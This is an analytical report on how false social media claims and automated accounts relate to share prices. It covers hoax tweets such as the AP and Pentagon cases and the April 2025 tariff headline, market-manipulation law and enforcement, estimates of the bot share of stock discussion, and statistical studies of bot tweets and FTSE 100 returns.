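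After a false claim of an explosion at the Pentagon, the Dow fell by about 80 points, or 0.25 percent, between 10:06 and 10:10 am, and recovered by 10:13 am. The S&P 500 went from a gain of 0.02 percent to a loss of 0.15 percent, then turned positive again. The local fire department denied the explosion at about 10:27 am, after prices had recovered. Traders could check the claim themselves, since a real explosion there would have produced many other photographs and live television coverage.

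The timing is consistent with the false claim having moved prices, but the evidence is much weaker than in the AP case. Share indices often move 0.2% within a few minutes, and negotiations over the US debt ceiling were also affecting prices that month. No trading profit or manipulation charge is publicly known.

### The false tariff headline, 7 April 2025

US shares fell by about 10 percent in the two trading days before 7 April, after President Donald Trump announced sweeping tariffs. On the morning of 7 April, a headline falsely reported that Kevin Hassett, his chief economic adviser, had said Trump was considering a 90-day pause in tariffs for every country except China. When asked about a pause in a television interview earlier that morning, Hassett had said that the president would decide.

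| New York time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 8:30 am | Fox News asks Hassett about a 90-day pause, and he does not commit to one |
| 9:30 am | The market opens, and the S&P 500 soon falls by more than 4 percent |
| About 10:08 am | Prices begin to rise quickly |
| 10:11 am | A small account publishes the headline, the earliest post on X that reporters identified |
| 10:13 am | Walter Bloomberg, an account with about 850,000 followers and no link to the news company, posts it |
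| About 10:15 am | The business channel CNBC puts the headline on air, and Reuters soon repeats it |
| About 10:18 am | The S&P 500 peaks at more than 3 percent above the previous day's close |
| From about 10:25 am | CNBC begins to correct the report, and the White House calls it fake news |
| About 10:40 am | Most of the gain has gone |

The value of S&P 500 companies swung by about $2.4 trillion, or more than 5 percent. This was far larger than the effect of the AP hoax, partly because investors were already nervous and knew that tariff policy could change at any moment.

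Prices started to rise before the first known posts, so those posts cannot have caused the start of the rally. The headline may already have been circulating in private chats or on trading desks. Some traders may have misread the interview, or bought because shares had fallen so far. Prices rose further as the claim reached larger audiences and fell back after the denial, so the false report probably caused much of that later swing, though it is unclear which post or broadcast had the most effect.

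The claim also came close to being true. On 9 April Trump announced a 90-day pause on the higher tariffs for most countries, while raising those on China, and the S&P 500 rose by about 9.5 percent that day. A price reversal is therefore good evidence that investors stopped believing a report, but it doesn't prove that the event won't happen.

No public evidence shows that a bot network started or drove the rally. Software may have helped some accounts copy headlines quickly, but the claim reached most investors through a widely followed account, a television channel and a news agency. It is also not publicly known whether anyone planned the false headline or profited from it.

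### What the law requires

Craig seems to have believed that he was safe if he made no money. In an exchange about the false tweets, he asked "what could you arrest them for??" and implied that only someone who had profited could be liable for securities fraud. He was wrong under US law, and would also have been wrong under UK and EU law.

The main US rule, Rule 10b-5, forbids deceiving people in connection with the purchase or sale of a security. The SEC used it against Craig. The SEC has to prove that the defendant made a false or misleading statement or used some other deceptive scheme, and that the deception was material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably have considered it important. It also has to prove scienter, an intention to deceive or, in most courts, serious recklessness. It does not have to prove that the price moved, although a 28 percent fall is useful evidence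 that a claim was material. It also does not have to prove that a particular investor believed the statement or that the defendant made a profit.

A separate US provision, section 9(a)(2) of the Securities Exchange Act, covers manipulation through trading. It applies when someone makes a series of trades that creates apparent activity in a security or moves its price, in order to induce others to buy or sell. Prosecutors charged Craig under a criminal securities fraud statute that also covers attempts.

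Unlike the SEC, private investors who sue for damages under Rule 10b-5 must show that they relied on the deception and that it caused their loss. The second requirement is called loss causation. *Judge Mostly Upholds Verdict Against Musk In Stock-Price Manipulation Case* (Mealey's, 2026) describes a recent example. Twitter investors had won a jury verdict against Elon Musk over statements he made before buying the company. The judge upheld most of the verdict but rejected the claim over one tweet because the investors had not provided enough evidence that it caused their losses.

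The EU's Market Abuse Regulation forbids spreading information that gives, or is likely to give, false or misleading signals about the supply, demand or price of a security, if the person knew or ought to have known that the information was false. This civil rule can therefore cover people who post false information carelessly as well as those who lie. The UK kept a version of the regulation after leaving the EU. A likely effect is enough for a breach, and Svea hovrätt, the appeal court in Stockholm, applied the same principle to trading in a case about share purchases, describing a ban on conduct that gives "or can be expected to give" false signals.

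EU countries must make serious, intentional market manipulation a crime. Colliander (2026) reports in *Lät ChatGPT fejka miljardbud* that the Stockholm appeal court recently classed hyping shares on X as gross market manipulation. In the UK, the Financial Services Act 2012 makes it a crime to mislead investors knowingly or recklessly in order to influence their decisions. Woolcott's prosecutors instead used general fraud and forgery law. Fraud by false representation requires a dishonest false statement and an intention to gain or to cause someone a loss, but nobody has to believe the statement. Woolcott could therefore be guilty even though Baay was suspicious and the market never heard about the bid.

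These rules don't require a price effect because that would let a fraudster whose lie failed escape liability, and would make every trial depend on a statistical argument about what the price would otherwise have done. Legal cases are therefore an imperfect guide to how false claims affect markets. A conviction for manipulation may involve no price movement at all, and the $2.4 trillion swing of April 2025 has produced no known finding of manipulation.

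### How investigators link an account to a trader

Investigators can start with the trades or with the social media account that posted the false claim. Stockbrokers keep records of who placed each order, and UK firms also report their clients' transactions to the FCA, so a regulator can list everyone who bought a share shortly before a false announcement. Social media companies may hold the email address, phone number and IP addresses connected with an account. The case is much stronger when the trading records and the account details identify the same person.

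Craig left several links between himself and the hoaxes. According to the indictment, he opened the fake Muddy Waters account under the alias "Shun Ho", using a Gmail address he had created earlier, and traded through his girlfriend's brokerage account. He also discussed the hoaxes on Twitter under other names, including @dunragit, after the Scottish village where he lived.

The FCA traced Woolcott through transaction reports, phone records, receipts and security-camera footage. Investigators linked three phone numbers he had used for different invented people to a single handset. Colliander reports that the forged papers had come from a shop in Blackheath and that a parking payment placed his car nearby. Baay also picked him out at an identification procedure. Most of this evidence came from what Woolcott did offline, and a person who only posted online would have left less of it.

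Bots would add another step to an investigation, because a customer may rent accounts from a seller in a different country, and the technical records may lead to the seller rather than the customer who ordered the posts. Investigators would then need a payment or a message to connect that customer with the trades. Brokerage records would not help if the customer never traded, as seems to have been true of the AP hackers.

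### Single trusted accounts and bot networks

The three clearest examples of posts moving prices are the AP hoax and Craig's tweets about Audience and Sarepta. Each came from one account that looked credible, either because it was real or because it imitated a known firm. None of them required a bot network. A later hack worked the same way. In January 2024, criminals took over the SEC's X account and posted that the agency had approved new bitcoin funds, and the price of bitcoin jumped before falling back. CPA Practice Advisor's *Man Who Hacked SEC, Caused Bitcoin Value to Plummet* describes how one man used a false identity card to take over a phone number and receive the account's security reset codes. His co-conspirators then got into the account and posted the message.

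The other cases fit this pattern less well. The Pentagon picture spread through several accounts and had at most a tiny effect. The tariff headline passed through a chain of sources and moved prices most as it reached the largest audiences. CYNK had the biggest percentage rise, but the SEC mentioned neither a trusted account nor a bot network in its explanation.

The timing suggests that how many people see a claim matters more than when it was first posted. Craig's first tweet about Audience had been public for more than two and a half hours before the price fell, and the Pentagon picture had circulated for at least an hour. Bots might help a claim reach more people by making it visible to someone with real followers. None of these cases shows bots doing this, but they don't rule it out, because nobody has published a full record of who saw and reposted each claim.

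Single accounts may also look more effective than bot networks because observers can compare the exact time of one shocking message with a price chart. A thousand bots promoting a small company over three weeks would produce a gradual rise with no obvious starting point, which would be hard to separate from the effects of ordinary news. The cases show that a large price move doesn't require bots, but they are much weaker evidence about whether bots can cause a slow one.

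### Which attempts enter the record

Craig made a third attempt in July 2013, when he used the fake Muddy Waters account again to announce a government investigation into Intuitive Surgical, a maker of surgical robots. The market did not react, and he did not trade. This failure is public only because his earlier tweets had caused two sharp falls, which gave the SEC a reason to examine everything else he had posted. On their own, the Intuitive Surgical tweets would probably have attracted no attention.

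Regulators and journalists mostly notice false claims after something dramatic happens. Suppose 1,000 false posts about companies appear in a year and five of them move a price. If investigators open cases on four of those five and one of the other 995, 80 percent of the cases will involve a price move, even though only 0.5 percent of the posts caused one. The real numbers are unknown, so case records cannot show how often false posts move prices.

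Selection may distort the profits in the opposite direction, because careless manipulators are easier to identify. Craig traded too late and named one of his accounts after his village. Woolcott posted his forgeries from a shop near his home. Colliander compares him with Jonathan Larmore, an American property investor who received a five-year prison sentence over a fake 2023 bid for the office company WeWork, even though he made no money from it. A more careful manipulator might earn far more than the tiny profits in these files and never be identified.

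Enforcement also depends on what investigators choose to look for. The SEC's undercover work on paid articles, for instance, uncovered a type of fraud that did not depend on a single dramatic price move. Bot campaigns may be rare in case records because their operators are hard to trace or because few campaigns achieve anything. Distinguishing between these explanations requires data beyond case records on ordinary discussion of shares, including the many posts that nobody investigated.

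## How much stock discussion comes from automated accounts

Counts of everyday stock posts avoid much of the bias in case records because researchers usually collect the posts without first looking for a dramatic price move. Published estimates of how much of this discussion is automated still range from about 5 percent to 71 percent. Much of that range arises because some studies counted posts, some counted accounts, and others counted only the accounts behind activity that already looked suspicious.

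Estimates of the share of discussion that comes from bots can differ greatly depending on whether they count accounts or posts. If one bot posts 90 messages about a company and nine people post ten in total, bots make up 10 percent of the accounts but 90 percent of the posts. *Social Media Bot Detection Research* cites work by Shao and colleagues (2018) on Twitter accounts that shared low-credibility articles. About 6 percent of the sampled accounts appeared to be bots, but they spread 31 percent of the tweets.

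### Cashtag piggybacking

The 71 percent figure comes from Cresci and colleagues, who ran the first large study of bots in stock discussion. They started with a list of 6,689 stocks on the main US exchanges and collected about 9 million tweets from May to September 2017 that included at least one of those stocks' cashtags. Many tweets included several cashtags, so the data covered 30,032 companies in five markets. About three-quarters of these companies traded over the counter.

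The researchers then counted the tweets about each listed stock hour by hour. They flagged a burst whenever the count exceeded the stock's average by more than ten standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how much the hourly count normally varies. For example, a stock averaging 20 tweets an hour with a standard deviation of 15 would need more than 170 tweets in an hour. They found 1,926 bursts, which consisted mostly of reposts and tweets listing many tickers.

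Companies that people mention together usually have something in common, such as their industry. To test this, Cresci et al. (2018), in *Cashtag piggybacking*, a longer version of the study, gave each tweet a score for how mixed its companies were:

score = (−Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ) ÷ log₂ X

X is the number of companies in the tweet, and pᵢ is the proportion of them in industry i. The score is 0 if all the companies are in one industry and 1 if they are all in different ones. A tweet naming two banks and two drug makers scores 0.5. The median tweet in a burst scored above 0.5 whether the researchers grouped companies by broad economic sector or by narrow line of business. On average, burst tweets mixed industries more than tweets in the dataset as a whole.

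The companies' market values also varied more than those in 10,000 randomly drawn groups with the same number of companies, so very large and very small companies appeared together more often than chance would explain. During bursts, the number of tweets about a company was less closely related to its size. The rank correlation between market value and number of tweets would be 1 if larger companies always got more tweets. For New York Stock Exchange companies, it was 0.63 across the whole dataset but 0.35 in bursts. For over-the-counter companies, it fell from 0.08 to −0.27, so smaller companies tended to get more tweets during bursts.

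The researchers named this practice cashtag piggybacking. Anyone searching for $AAPL also sees the obscure tickers listed beside it. An automated list of the day's biggest gainers and losers would also mix companies of different industries and sizes, so the pattern alone doesn't prove that someone was promoting the small stocks, though such a list is a weaker explanation for the mass reposting.

The data were limited because an over-the-counter stock could enter only by appearing beside a stock on the original list. To check the effect of this, the researchers collected tweets about all 22,956 over-the-counter stocks for 12 days, as the supplement to *Cashtag piggybacking* describes. They found no bursts at the original threshold and only 14 at a lower one, which suggests that these stocks get little attention on their own. Two tweets from the smaller bursts promoted Unique Pizza & Subs,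 one by adding the word "Rihanna" and the other by linking to a video related to Donald Trump.

In the last step, the researchers looked for bots by searching for groups of accounts with suspiciously similar sequences of actions. This method needed so much computing that they applied it only to the 100 largest bursts. It classified as bots 18,509 (71 percent) of the 25,957 accounts that had posted or reposted in those bursts. Twitter suspended 9,490 (37 percent) of the 25,957 between November 2017 and May 2018.

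The suspensions give the classification some support. Twitter suspended 8,887 of the supposed bots, or 48 percent, but only 8 percent of the other accounts. However, Twitter also suspends accounts for reasons other than automation, and it did not suspend about half of the supposed bots.

The 71 percent figure covers only accounts that took part in the 100 largest bursts, so it is not the bot share of all stock discussion. Cresci and colleagues warn that smaller bursts might give different results. The 18,509 supposed bots make up about 0.7 or 4 percent of all users in the dataset, depending on which of the paper's two totals is right (about 2.5 million or 467,241), though the researchers didn't test the remaining users. *Social Media Bot Detection Research* presents the 71 percent as the share of bots among users discussing low-value stocks, which is a much broader group than the one sampled.

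Tardelli, Tesconi and Cresci (2022) later found, in *Detecting inorganic financial campaigns on Twitter*, that the more viral a stock was, the more of its virality came from bots. They found the same pattern when they counted suspended accounts instead. This is another reason not to generalise from the largest bursts.

### Counts of ordinary discussion

The lowest estimate comes from Fan and colleagues, who collected tweets naming large British companies from August 2015 to July 2018. The average company received 1,852 tweets a day, of which about 97, or 5 percent, came from bots. The researchers searched for company names, so they counted complaints about Barclays cash machines as well as comments on Barclays shares. Bot activity was far above average on some days. On 29 March 2017, bot tweets mentioning Barclays jumped from 5 to 14,668.

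David Kirsch and Mohsen Chowdhury, of the University of Maryland, studied tweets about Tesla from its stock-market listing in 2010 to the end of 2020. According to Smith Brain Trust's *The Twitter Bots that Boost Tesla* (2022), bots posted 23 percent of the 157,000 tweets with the hashtag #TSLA. The cashtag $TSLA appeared in 4.2 million tweets, and bots among the 400 most active accounts posted about 10 percent of them. That figure excludes any less active bots, so the full share may be higher. Kirsch and Chowdhury found similar bot shares for Amazon and Apple.

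The most recent figures come from Cyabra, which sells software for detecting fake accounts. Cyabra's *The Fake Networks Manipulating Stock Market Conversations* attributes 13 percent of stock-market conversation in 2024 and 17 percent in 2025 to fake profiles. The company followed ten tickers on X, using software that assesses more than 500 features of an account's behaviour and context, such as how often it posts and whom it interacts with. Cyabra claims the software is more than 90 percent accurate, but even at that rate, many of the profiles it flagged could belong to real users.

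Cyabra counts fake profiles, so its total would include sockpuppets but might leave out an openly automated price feed. The increase from 2024 to 2025 also depends on the choice of tickers. For Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's investment company, the proportion of fake profiles rose from 21 to 35 percent. If all ten tickers counted equally, it alone would account for 1.4 points of the 4-percentage-point overall increase.

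Cyabra also has a commercial interest in finding a growing problem. Its report advises investor-relations teams to watch for fake activity around their company's ticker and invites readers to get in touch. The company has published higher numbers for narrower samples. Its *Stock Manipulation on Social Media* puts the fake share at 26 percent of the accounts discussing five leading stocks. SiliconANGLE's *Cyabra exposes disinformation campaign on X targeting Intel's stock price* (2024) reports that Cyabra traced 22 percent of conversation about Intel shares over about a week in spring 2024 to fake profiles. The result depends heavily on which stocks and weeks the company examines.

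| Source | Discussion examined | What the percentage counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | 55 large British companies, 2015–2018 | Posts by bots | About 5% |
| Smith Brain Trust | #TSLA, 2010–2020 | Posts by bots | 23% |
| Smith Brain Trust | $TSLA, 2010–2020 | Posts by bots among the 400 most active accounts | About 10% |
| Cresci et al. | 100 largest bursts of US stock discussion, 2017 | Accounts classified as bots | 71% |
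| Cyabra | Ten tickers on X, 2024 and 2025 | Conversation from fake profiles | 13%, then 17% |

Outside the largest bursts, these estimates range from about 5 to 23 percent. The studies used different detection methods, companies and search terms, so their estimates don't show a trend. There seems to be no independent estimate for 2025 or 2026. *Strategic bot activity in financial social media* appeared in 2026, but it uses tweets from 2019 to 2022 to examine which stocks bots target. Bots reacted more strongly to bad days in stocks that many analysts follow, so a count based on a few famous tickers may not apply to the rest of the market.

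Evidence from other platforms is thinner and mostly concerns cryptocurrency. In *Charting the Landscape of Online Cryptocurrency Manipulation*, Nizzoli, Tardelli and colleagues (2020) collected more than 50 million messages from Twitter and the chat services Telegram and Discord over three months. More than 56 percent of the Twitter accounts that shared invitations to Telegram or Discord channels were bots or had been suspended. Like Cresci's 71 percent, this figure describes a particular group of accounts, not cryptocurrency discussion in general. The researchers looked for bots only on Twitter, so the study gives no bot share for Telegram or Discord. There also seem to be no comparable counts for stock discussion on Reddit or Stocktwits, a social network for investors.

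### What the accounts post

Much of what finance bots post is dull. Fan and colleagues looked at the words bots used most often and found that bots mentioning manufacturers and service companies mainly advertised products and posted news of deals, launches and mergers. Bots mentioning banks and other financial companies used terms such as "rate", "profit", "target" and "buy".

The Tesla bots mostly wrote their own tweets, often linking to favourable news about the company. Bots that mentioned Amazon or Apple tended to promote technology shares or the stock market in general. The piggybacking bots wrote much less and mainly reposted. *Characterizing Social Bots Spreading Financial Disinformation* (Tardelli, Cresci and Tesconi, 2020) reports that these bots had similar names, biographies, profile pictures and creation dates. The accounts looked so crude that the researchers suspected they were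 aimed at trading programs rather than people. That is a reasonable guess, but an operator who didn't bother to make the accounts convincing would have produced the same result.

Some bots send people to scams on other platforms. In the cryptocurrency study, 93 percent of the invitations that Twitter bots shared led to Telegram channels involved in pump-and-dump schemes. Nizzoli and colleagues found 296 such channels and another 432 promoting Ponzi schemes, which pay earlier investors with money from later ones. Together these made up about a fifth of the Telegram channels, while Discord had very little of either kind of scheme.

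The fake profiles in Cyabra's report imitate experts. Some pose as successful traders and others as alert services, using phrases such as "price target" without any analysis. One account, created in May 2025, devoted about 80 percent of its posts to arguing that Tesla was a bad investment. Cyabra reports that it made more than 17,400 posts and averaged more than 18 a day. At 18 a day, that total would take over two and a half years, so the two numbers probably measure different things.

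Automated accounts can produce a large share of the discussion and still reach few people. In 2025, the 1,188 fake accounts promoting Berkshire Hathaway received about 2,000 likes, replies and other responses, or fewer than two each. They had nearly 400,000 views in total, or about 340 per account for the whole year. The network seems unlikely to have affected the share price of such a large company unless a few of those views came from people with large followings or from trading programs.

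### How much of it is false

No study seems to have measured what percentage of finance bots' posts are demonstrably false. Bot counts are based on how accounts behave, so researchers would have to check the posts' claims separately. Many posts, such as advertisements, contain no claims to check.

The anti-Tesla account shows why a fake profile is a poor guide to whether a claim is false. According to Cyabra, the account claimed that sales were declining in markets such as Europe and China, that Tesla's robotaxi plans were unrealistic, and that the company hadn't meaningfully innovated since the Model Y. Tesla's European sales did fall in 2025, and the other two claims are largely opinions. Similarly, someone who falsely poses as an experienced trader may still post accurate information about a company.

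Cyabra's 17 percent therefore doesn't measure how much stock discussion is misinformation. The true figure could be much lower, or higher if real users post many false claims. Researchers could measure it by checking the verifiable claims in a random sample of posts against company filings and reliable news reports. To tell whether bots are less accurate than people, they would need to check posts by both.

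### Why people run these accounts

Some operators probably want to move a price. Cashtag piggybacking makes most sense as an attempt to get people or programs to buy obscure stocks, but Cresci et al. had no trading records showing that the operators owned those stocks. Kirsch describes corporate bot campaigns as "corporate computational propaganda", a way for companies to distribute favourable messages, but he and Chowdhury don't know whether the people who created the Tesla bots had any financial interest in the company.

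Others can earn money from attention alone. On 17 September 2026, X filed a claim at the High Court in London against two men living in Preston, in north-west England, and unidentified others. X accused them of running a network of Bitcoin accounts on its platform to collect money from Creator Revenue Sharing, a programme that paid users based on engagement with their posts.

Torpey (2026), in *Elon Musk's X Sues Bitcoin Account Network It Says Farmed £207,000*, describes how X says the scheme worked. Six accounts joined the programme between August 2023 and February 2026. They posted identical or nearly identical "BREAKING" news and price charts within minutes of each other, and in one case 11 seconds apart. They liked and reposted each other's posts, while at least three supporting accounts added replies such as "Massive" and "Bullish". X put the payouts at at least £207,384, or about £35,000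 per enrolled account. It also accused one of the men of selling engagement to other users.

X won a default judgment on 20 November because the men hadn't responded to the claim, according to *马斯克X胜诉比特币刷量机器人 警告诈骗者勿惹X* (2026), published by the Chinese financial news site 中财网. The court didn't test the allegations at trial, the amounts are X's own estimates, and the men could still ask the court to set the judgment aside. X sued for deceit, conspiracy and breach of contract. Its case rests on coordination and fake engagement, which people can also produce by hand, although the site's headline calls the accounts bots. The alleged scheme would have paid out whether or not the price of bitcoin moved.

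People who earn money from engagement have a reason to post about stocks that are already attracting attention, even if they don't own them. This could partly explain why *Strategic bot activity in financial social media* found bots gathering around visible stocks that were falling. Paydarzarnaghi and Rakowski conclude that bots intensify market stress, but accounts looking for an audience would post about the same stocks on the same days.

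X stopped paying under the old programme on 7 September 2026 and replaced it with one that rewards original content. If copied posts about shares become much less common after that date, that would suggest payouts were a major reason for them.

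## Statistical studies of bot posts and prices

Researchers test whether share prices respond to bots by comparing many days of heavy automated posting with many quieter days. The clearest price effects appear in the stocks of very small companies. Among large companies, heavy bot posting is associated with higher trading volume and volatility, but at most very weakly with returns.

### Stock tips about tiny companies

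Before promoters had social media bots, they used software to send stock tips by e-mail. *Spam Works* (Frieder and Zittrain, 2007) cites an estimate that these tips made up 15 percent of all spam. Spammers sent much of it through home computers infected with viruses, which kept the cost very low. Researchers can use market data to test the effect of stock tips because people who fall for one buy the stock rather than reply to the sender, so their response should appear in its price and trading volume.

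Frieder and Zittrain started with 1.8 million spam messages, nearly all from an online group where people reported spam to network administrators. They used software to pick out 75,415 messages that contained the word "stock" and something resembling a ticker symbol, then grouped these by stock and date and checked the groups by hand. This left 3,669 combinations of a stock and a day, covering more than 500 stocks, all traded on Pink Sheets, an over-the-counter market. They compared these with prices from January 2004 to July 2005.

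Prices rose before the day with the most e-mails and fell afterwards. For stocks with above-average promotion, a spammer who bought the day before the e-mails started and sold on the peak day would have gained 4.29 percent on average. Someone who bought on the peak day and sold two days after the e-mails stopped would have lost about 5.5 percent.

These figures leave out trading costs, which can be high in such stocks. If dealers buy a share at 10 cents and sell it at 10.5 cents, buying and reselling costs almost 5 percent, enough to wipe out the spammer's average gain. The sums were also small. Frieder and Zittrain estimated that one round of spamming involved less than $100,000.

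Trading volume rose on days of heavy promotion by more than chance would easily explain. Frieder and Zittrain also report that a promoted stock's chance of being the most actively traded in their sample rose from 4 percent on days without e-mails to 70 percent on days with them. This can't be literally true, because the sample contains several promoted stocks for each trading day and only one can be the most active. The percentages may refer to a smaller comparison group.

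The rise before the heaviest day is weak evidence that readers moved the price. Frieder and Zittrain point out that spammers may have chosen stocks that were already rising, or pushed the price up with their own purchases. Jonathan Lebed, a stock promoter whom the SEC pursued in 2000, bought shares equal to 17 to 46 percent of a stock's daily volume and sent his tips the same day. Under the square-root rule, purchases that large would alone raise the price by roughly 40 to 70 percent of the stock's daily volatility. The extra trading and the later fall are better evidence that readers responded, since a spammer who sells needs somebody to buy.

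Many of the e-mails disclosed in small print that the sender had a financial interest in the stock, and some readers apparently bought it anyway. The researchers did not check whether the e-mails' other claims were true, so the study measures the effect of automated promotion, whether or not it was false.

Böhme and Holz studied the same question in *The Effect of Stock Spam on Financial Markets* (2006). They used data from *Stock Spam Effectiveness Monitor*, a website run by Leonard Richardson. Every evening a script searched his inboxes for new stock tips and marked them on price charts. His data included only tips sent to his own e-mail addresses, whereas Frieder and Zittrain used reports from around the world.

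In *Market manipulation and suspicious stock recommendations on social media* (2017), Thomas Renault found a similar price pattern around surges of Twitter messages about tiny companies traded over the counter. Prices rose on the day of a surge and fell back over the next week. Fan and colleagues cite this as evidence that fraudsters could use social media to manipulate small companies' share prices.

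A pump-and-dump would produce this rise and fall, but so could investors overreacting to a genuine announcement that set off both the tweets and the buying. A surge in messages doesn't show that bots sent them. In cryptocurrency, organisers often announce the time of a pump in a chat group, so researchers can identify the scheme and its start much more easily.

### Measuring bot tweets about large British companies

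The most detailed study of bots and share prices covers far larger companies. Fan and colleagues matched their 69.76 million tweets about 55 FTSE 100 companies, from 2015 to 2018, to 37,674 daily observations, one per company per day, and to about 1.4 million five-minute trading intervals.

An account's behaviour on a given day counted as suspicious if it did any of the following:

- posted at least five tweets between midnight and 6 am London time
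- posted more than ten tweets in the day
- posted the same text three or more times

The researchers classed an account as a bot if more than half of its active days were suspicious. They then scored the tone of each tweet with TextBlob, a text-analysis program whose scores run from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). A tweet about Glencore "having a terrible time" scored −1, and one asking why Sainsbury's wanted to buy Argos scored 0.

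For each company and day, they calculated separate measures for tweets by people and by bots. The first measure is the overall tone:

positiveness = ln((1 + positive tweets) ÷ (1 + negative tweets))

With 60 positive and 30 negative tweets, positiveness is ln(61 ÷ 31), or about 0.68. The second measure is the logarithm of the number of tweets. The third is how far the tweets agree:

agreement = 1 − √(1 − ((positive − negative) ÷ (positive + negative))²)

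Agreement is 1 if all the positive and negative tweets point the same way and 0 if they split evenly.

The researchers then used a regression, a method that estimates how an outcome varies with one factor while holding the others constant:

Y = a + b₁P + b₂M + b₃A + c₁N + c₂R₋₁ + c₃Rₘ + company effect + error

Y is the outcome, such as the share's return, volatility or trading volume that day. P, M and A are the positiveness, number and agreement of tweets, and each enters the equation twice, once for people and once for bots. N is the number of articles about the company in the *Financial Times*, R₋₁ is the share's return the day before, and Rₘ is the return of the FTSE 100. The company effect accounts for lasting differences, such as Barclays always attracting more tweets than Bunzl, a packaging distributor. Tweets posted after the London market closed at 4:30 pm counted towards the next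 trading day.

### Daily and five-minute results

The number of bot tweets had no significant link with a share's return on the same day, but their tone did. More positive bot tweets were associated with slightly higher returns. The coefficient was 0.0165 for the tone of bot tweets and 0.0206 for the tone of human tweets.

Fan and colleagues write that a 1 percent increase in bot positiveness goes with a return 0.0165 percent higher, but their table suggests that the 0.0165 is in different units. The average FTSE 100 share should move roughly one for one with the index, yet the table gives the index a coefficient of only 0.53. That makes sense if the researchers measured every variable in standard deviations. The square of 0.53 is 0.28, which is also the proportion of the variation in returns that the whole regression explains. One would expect this match with variables in standard deviations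 if the index accounts for nearly all of the explained variation.

On this reading, the effect of tone is tiny. An increase of one standard deviation in bot positiveness (1.11, which roughly triples the ratio of positive to negative tweets) is associated with a return 0.03 percentage points higher (0.0165 times the standard deviation of returns, 1.82 percent). That is 30 pence on £1,000 of shares, compared with £5 in UK tax on buying them. If the variables are instead in their original units, the gain is 18 pence.

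The links with volume and volatility were stronger. Again assuming standardised units, a one-standard-deviation rise in the bot measure was associated with about 6 percent more trading and about 0.09 percentage points more volatility, compared with average volatility of 1.32 percent. The equivalent rise in human tweets was associated with about 13 percent more trading and 0.25 points more volatility. The study therefore found a stronger market response to human tweets than to bot tweets, although Chen summarises it as finding the reverse.

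Bot tweets were more strongly linked to trading volume and volatility on days when people also tweeted more. Fan and colleagues suggest that bots might start conversations that people then amplify. Large news events could produce the same pattern by prompting both people and bots to post. The daily numbers of human and bot tweets had a correlation of 0.73, so their effects are hard to separate.

Bot tweets were little help in predicting the next day's returns. Their tone had no significant link with those returns. A higher number of bot tweets was followed by slightly higher returns, but this link disappeared after adjustment for each share's usual response to the market. However, more bot tweets preceded higher trading volume and volatility.

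The five-minute data gave similar results. Neither the number nor the tone of bot tweets was significantly related to returns in the same five minutes or the next five. Fan and colleagues report a significant relationship between bots and returns at this frequency, but the bot coefficients in their tables don't support that. A higher number of bot tweets was associated with higher trading volume and volatility in both intervals.

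How the researchers handled overnight tweets may have created part of this five-minute link. They assigned everything posted between 4:30 pm and 8 am to the first five minutes of trading. That interval contains more than 15 hours of tweets, and trading at the open is often unusually busy and volatile. The controls they list do not include the time of day, so tweets could appear linked to heavy trading even if nobody acted on them.

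### After a surge in bot tweets

Fan and colleagues also ran an event study of sudden surges in bot tweets about a company. An increase counted as a surge if it was among the largest 5 percent of that company's daily changes, more than doubled the number of bot tweets, and added more than 100. The table shows the average changes around these surges. An asterisk marks results that would occur less than 5 percent of the time if there were no real effect.

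| Average change, in percentage points | All bot surges (695) | Positive bot surges (328) | Negative bot surges (181) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal return, same day | +0.04 | +0.07 | −0.13 |
| Abnormal return, next five days | +0.16 | −0.48\* | +0.21 |
| Volatility, same day | +0.16\* | +0.04 | +0.03 |
| Volatility, next five days | +0.39\* | +0.33\* | +0.12 |
| Trading volume, same day | −0.6 | −3.8 | −6.5\* |
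| Trading volume, next five days | +16.9\* | +11.9 | −3.9 |

Bot surges had no significant effect on the same day's return, though volatility was higher. Trading volume didn't rise until the next day. The 16.9-point increase is a five-day total, or a little over 3 percent a day. On the day of a negative surge, volume was lower than usual. If bots were setting off an immediate rush of trading, volume should have risen that day.

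Positive bot surges preceded an average abnormal return of −0.48 percent over the next five trading days. The fall resembles the end of a pump-and-dump, except that the shares did not rise significantly on the day of the surge. They might have risen earlier, but the published windows start on that day and would not show it.

The fall could also be a chance result. The researchers looked at three kinds of bot surge over three periods, which makes nine comparisons. If these were independent, there would be about a 37 percent chance of at least one significant result even if bots had no effect. The comparisons overlap, so that figure is only approximate. The fall also appeared when the researchers left out reposts, although many of the same surges probably remained in that sample.

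Surges can also cluster in time. The researchers counted surges in all tweets, human and automated, and found 29 on a single day in late January 2017. If bot surges clustered in the same way, one event affecting many companies could strongly influence the average.

Fan and colleagues describe a bounce-back after surges in negative tweets from all accounts. Shares fell 0.38 percent on the day of the surge and rose 0.29 percent over the next five days. When adjusted for the market, the fall was 0.25 percent and the rise was no longer significant. For reposts, the rise was clearer, at 0.33 percent after the same adjustment, but there was no significant fall beforehand. The evidence that negative tweets temporarily pushed prices down is therefore mixed.

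### Handbags, American evenings and ordinary news

Many of the tweets have nothing to do with shares, because some of the company names also mean other things. The sample includes Pearson and Morrison, which are also common surnames, and Persimmon and Carnival, which are also ordinary words. Tweets that mention Rolls-Royce are often about cars, but the listed company makes aircraft engines, not the cars. During surges in bot tweets about manufacturers, the most common words included "handbag", "leather" and "authentic". An advertisement calling a handbag beautiful could count as positive sentiment about Burberry's shares.

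Irrelevant tweets would usually weaken any statistical link, so the effect of bot posts about shares could be larger than measured. They also make a surge in tweets harder to interpret, because advertising for a new product might coincide with real news about the company, and investors might trade on that news.

The bot labels add more uncertainty. Midnight to 6 am in London is usually 7 pm to 1 am in New York, so an American who often posts in the evening could count as a bot. An account that appeared on only one day and posted eleven tweets would also count. Conversely, a program that posts a few differently worded updates each afternoon would pass as a person. Fan and colleagues obtained similar results when they required an account to meet all three criteria, and when they used Botometer, an automated detection tool. The results are therefore less likely to depend on one particular threshold,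 but all the methods could mislabel some of the same accounts.

Company news is a more serious problem. If a bank announces poor results, automated news accounts will post the headline while investors trade on the announcement. The number of *Financial Times* articles is a weak control for company news because the data average only 0.06 articles per company per day, or about one every 16 trading days. The control is zero on most days, including many when companies make announcements or analysts change their recommendations.

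Bots might also respond to price moves. To reduce this problem, the researchers repeated the analysis using only tweets posted before the London market opened at 8 am. The links between the number of bot tweets and that day's trading volume and volatility remained, at about two-thirds of their previous size. The link between tone and abnormal returns was no longer significant.

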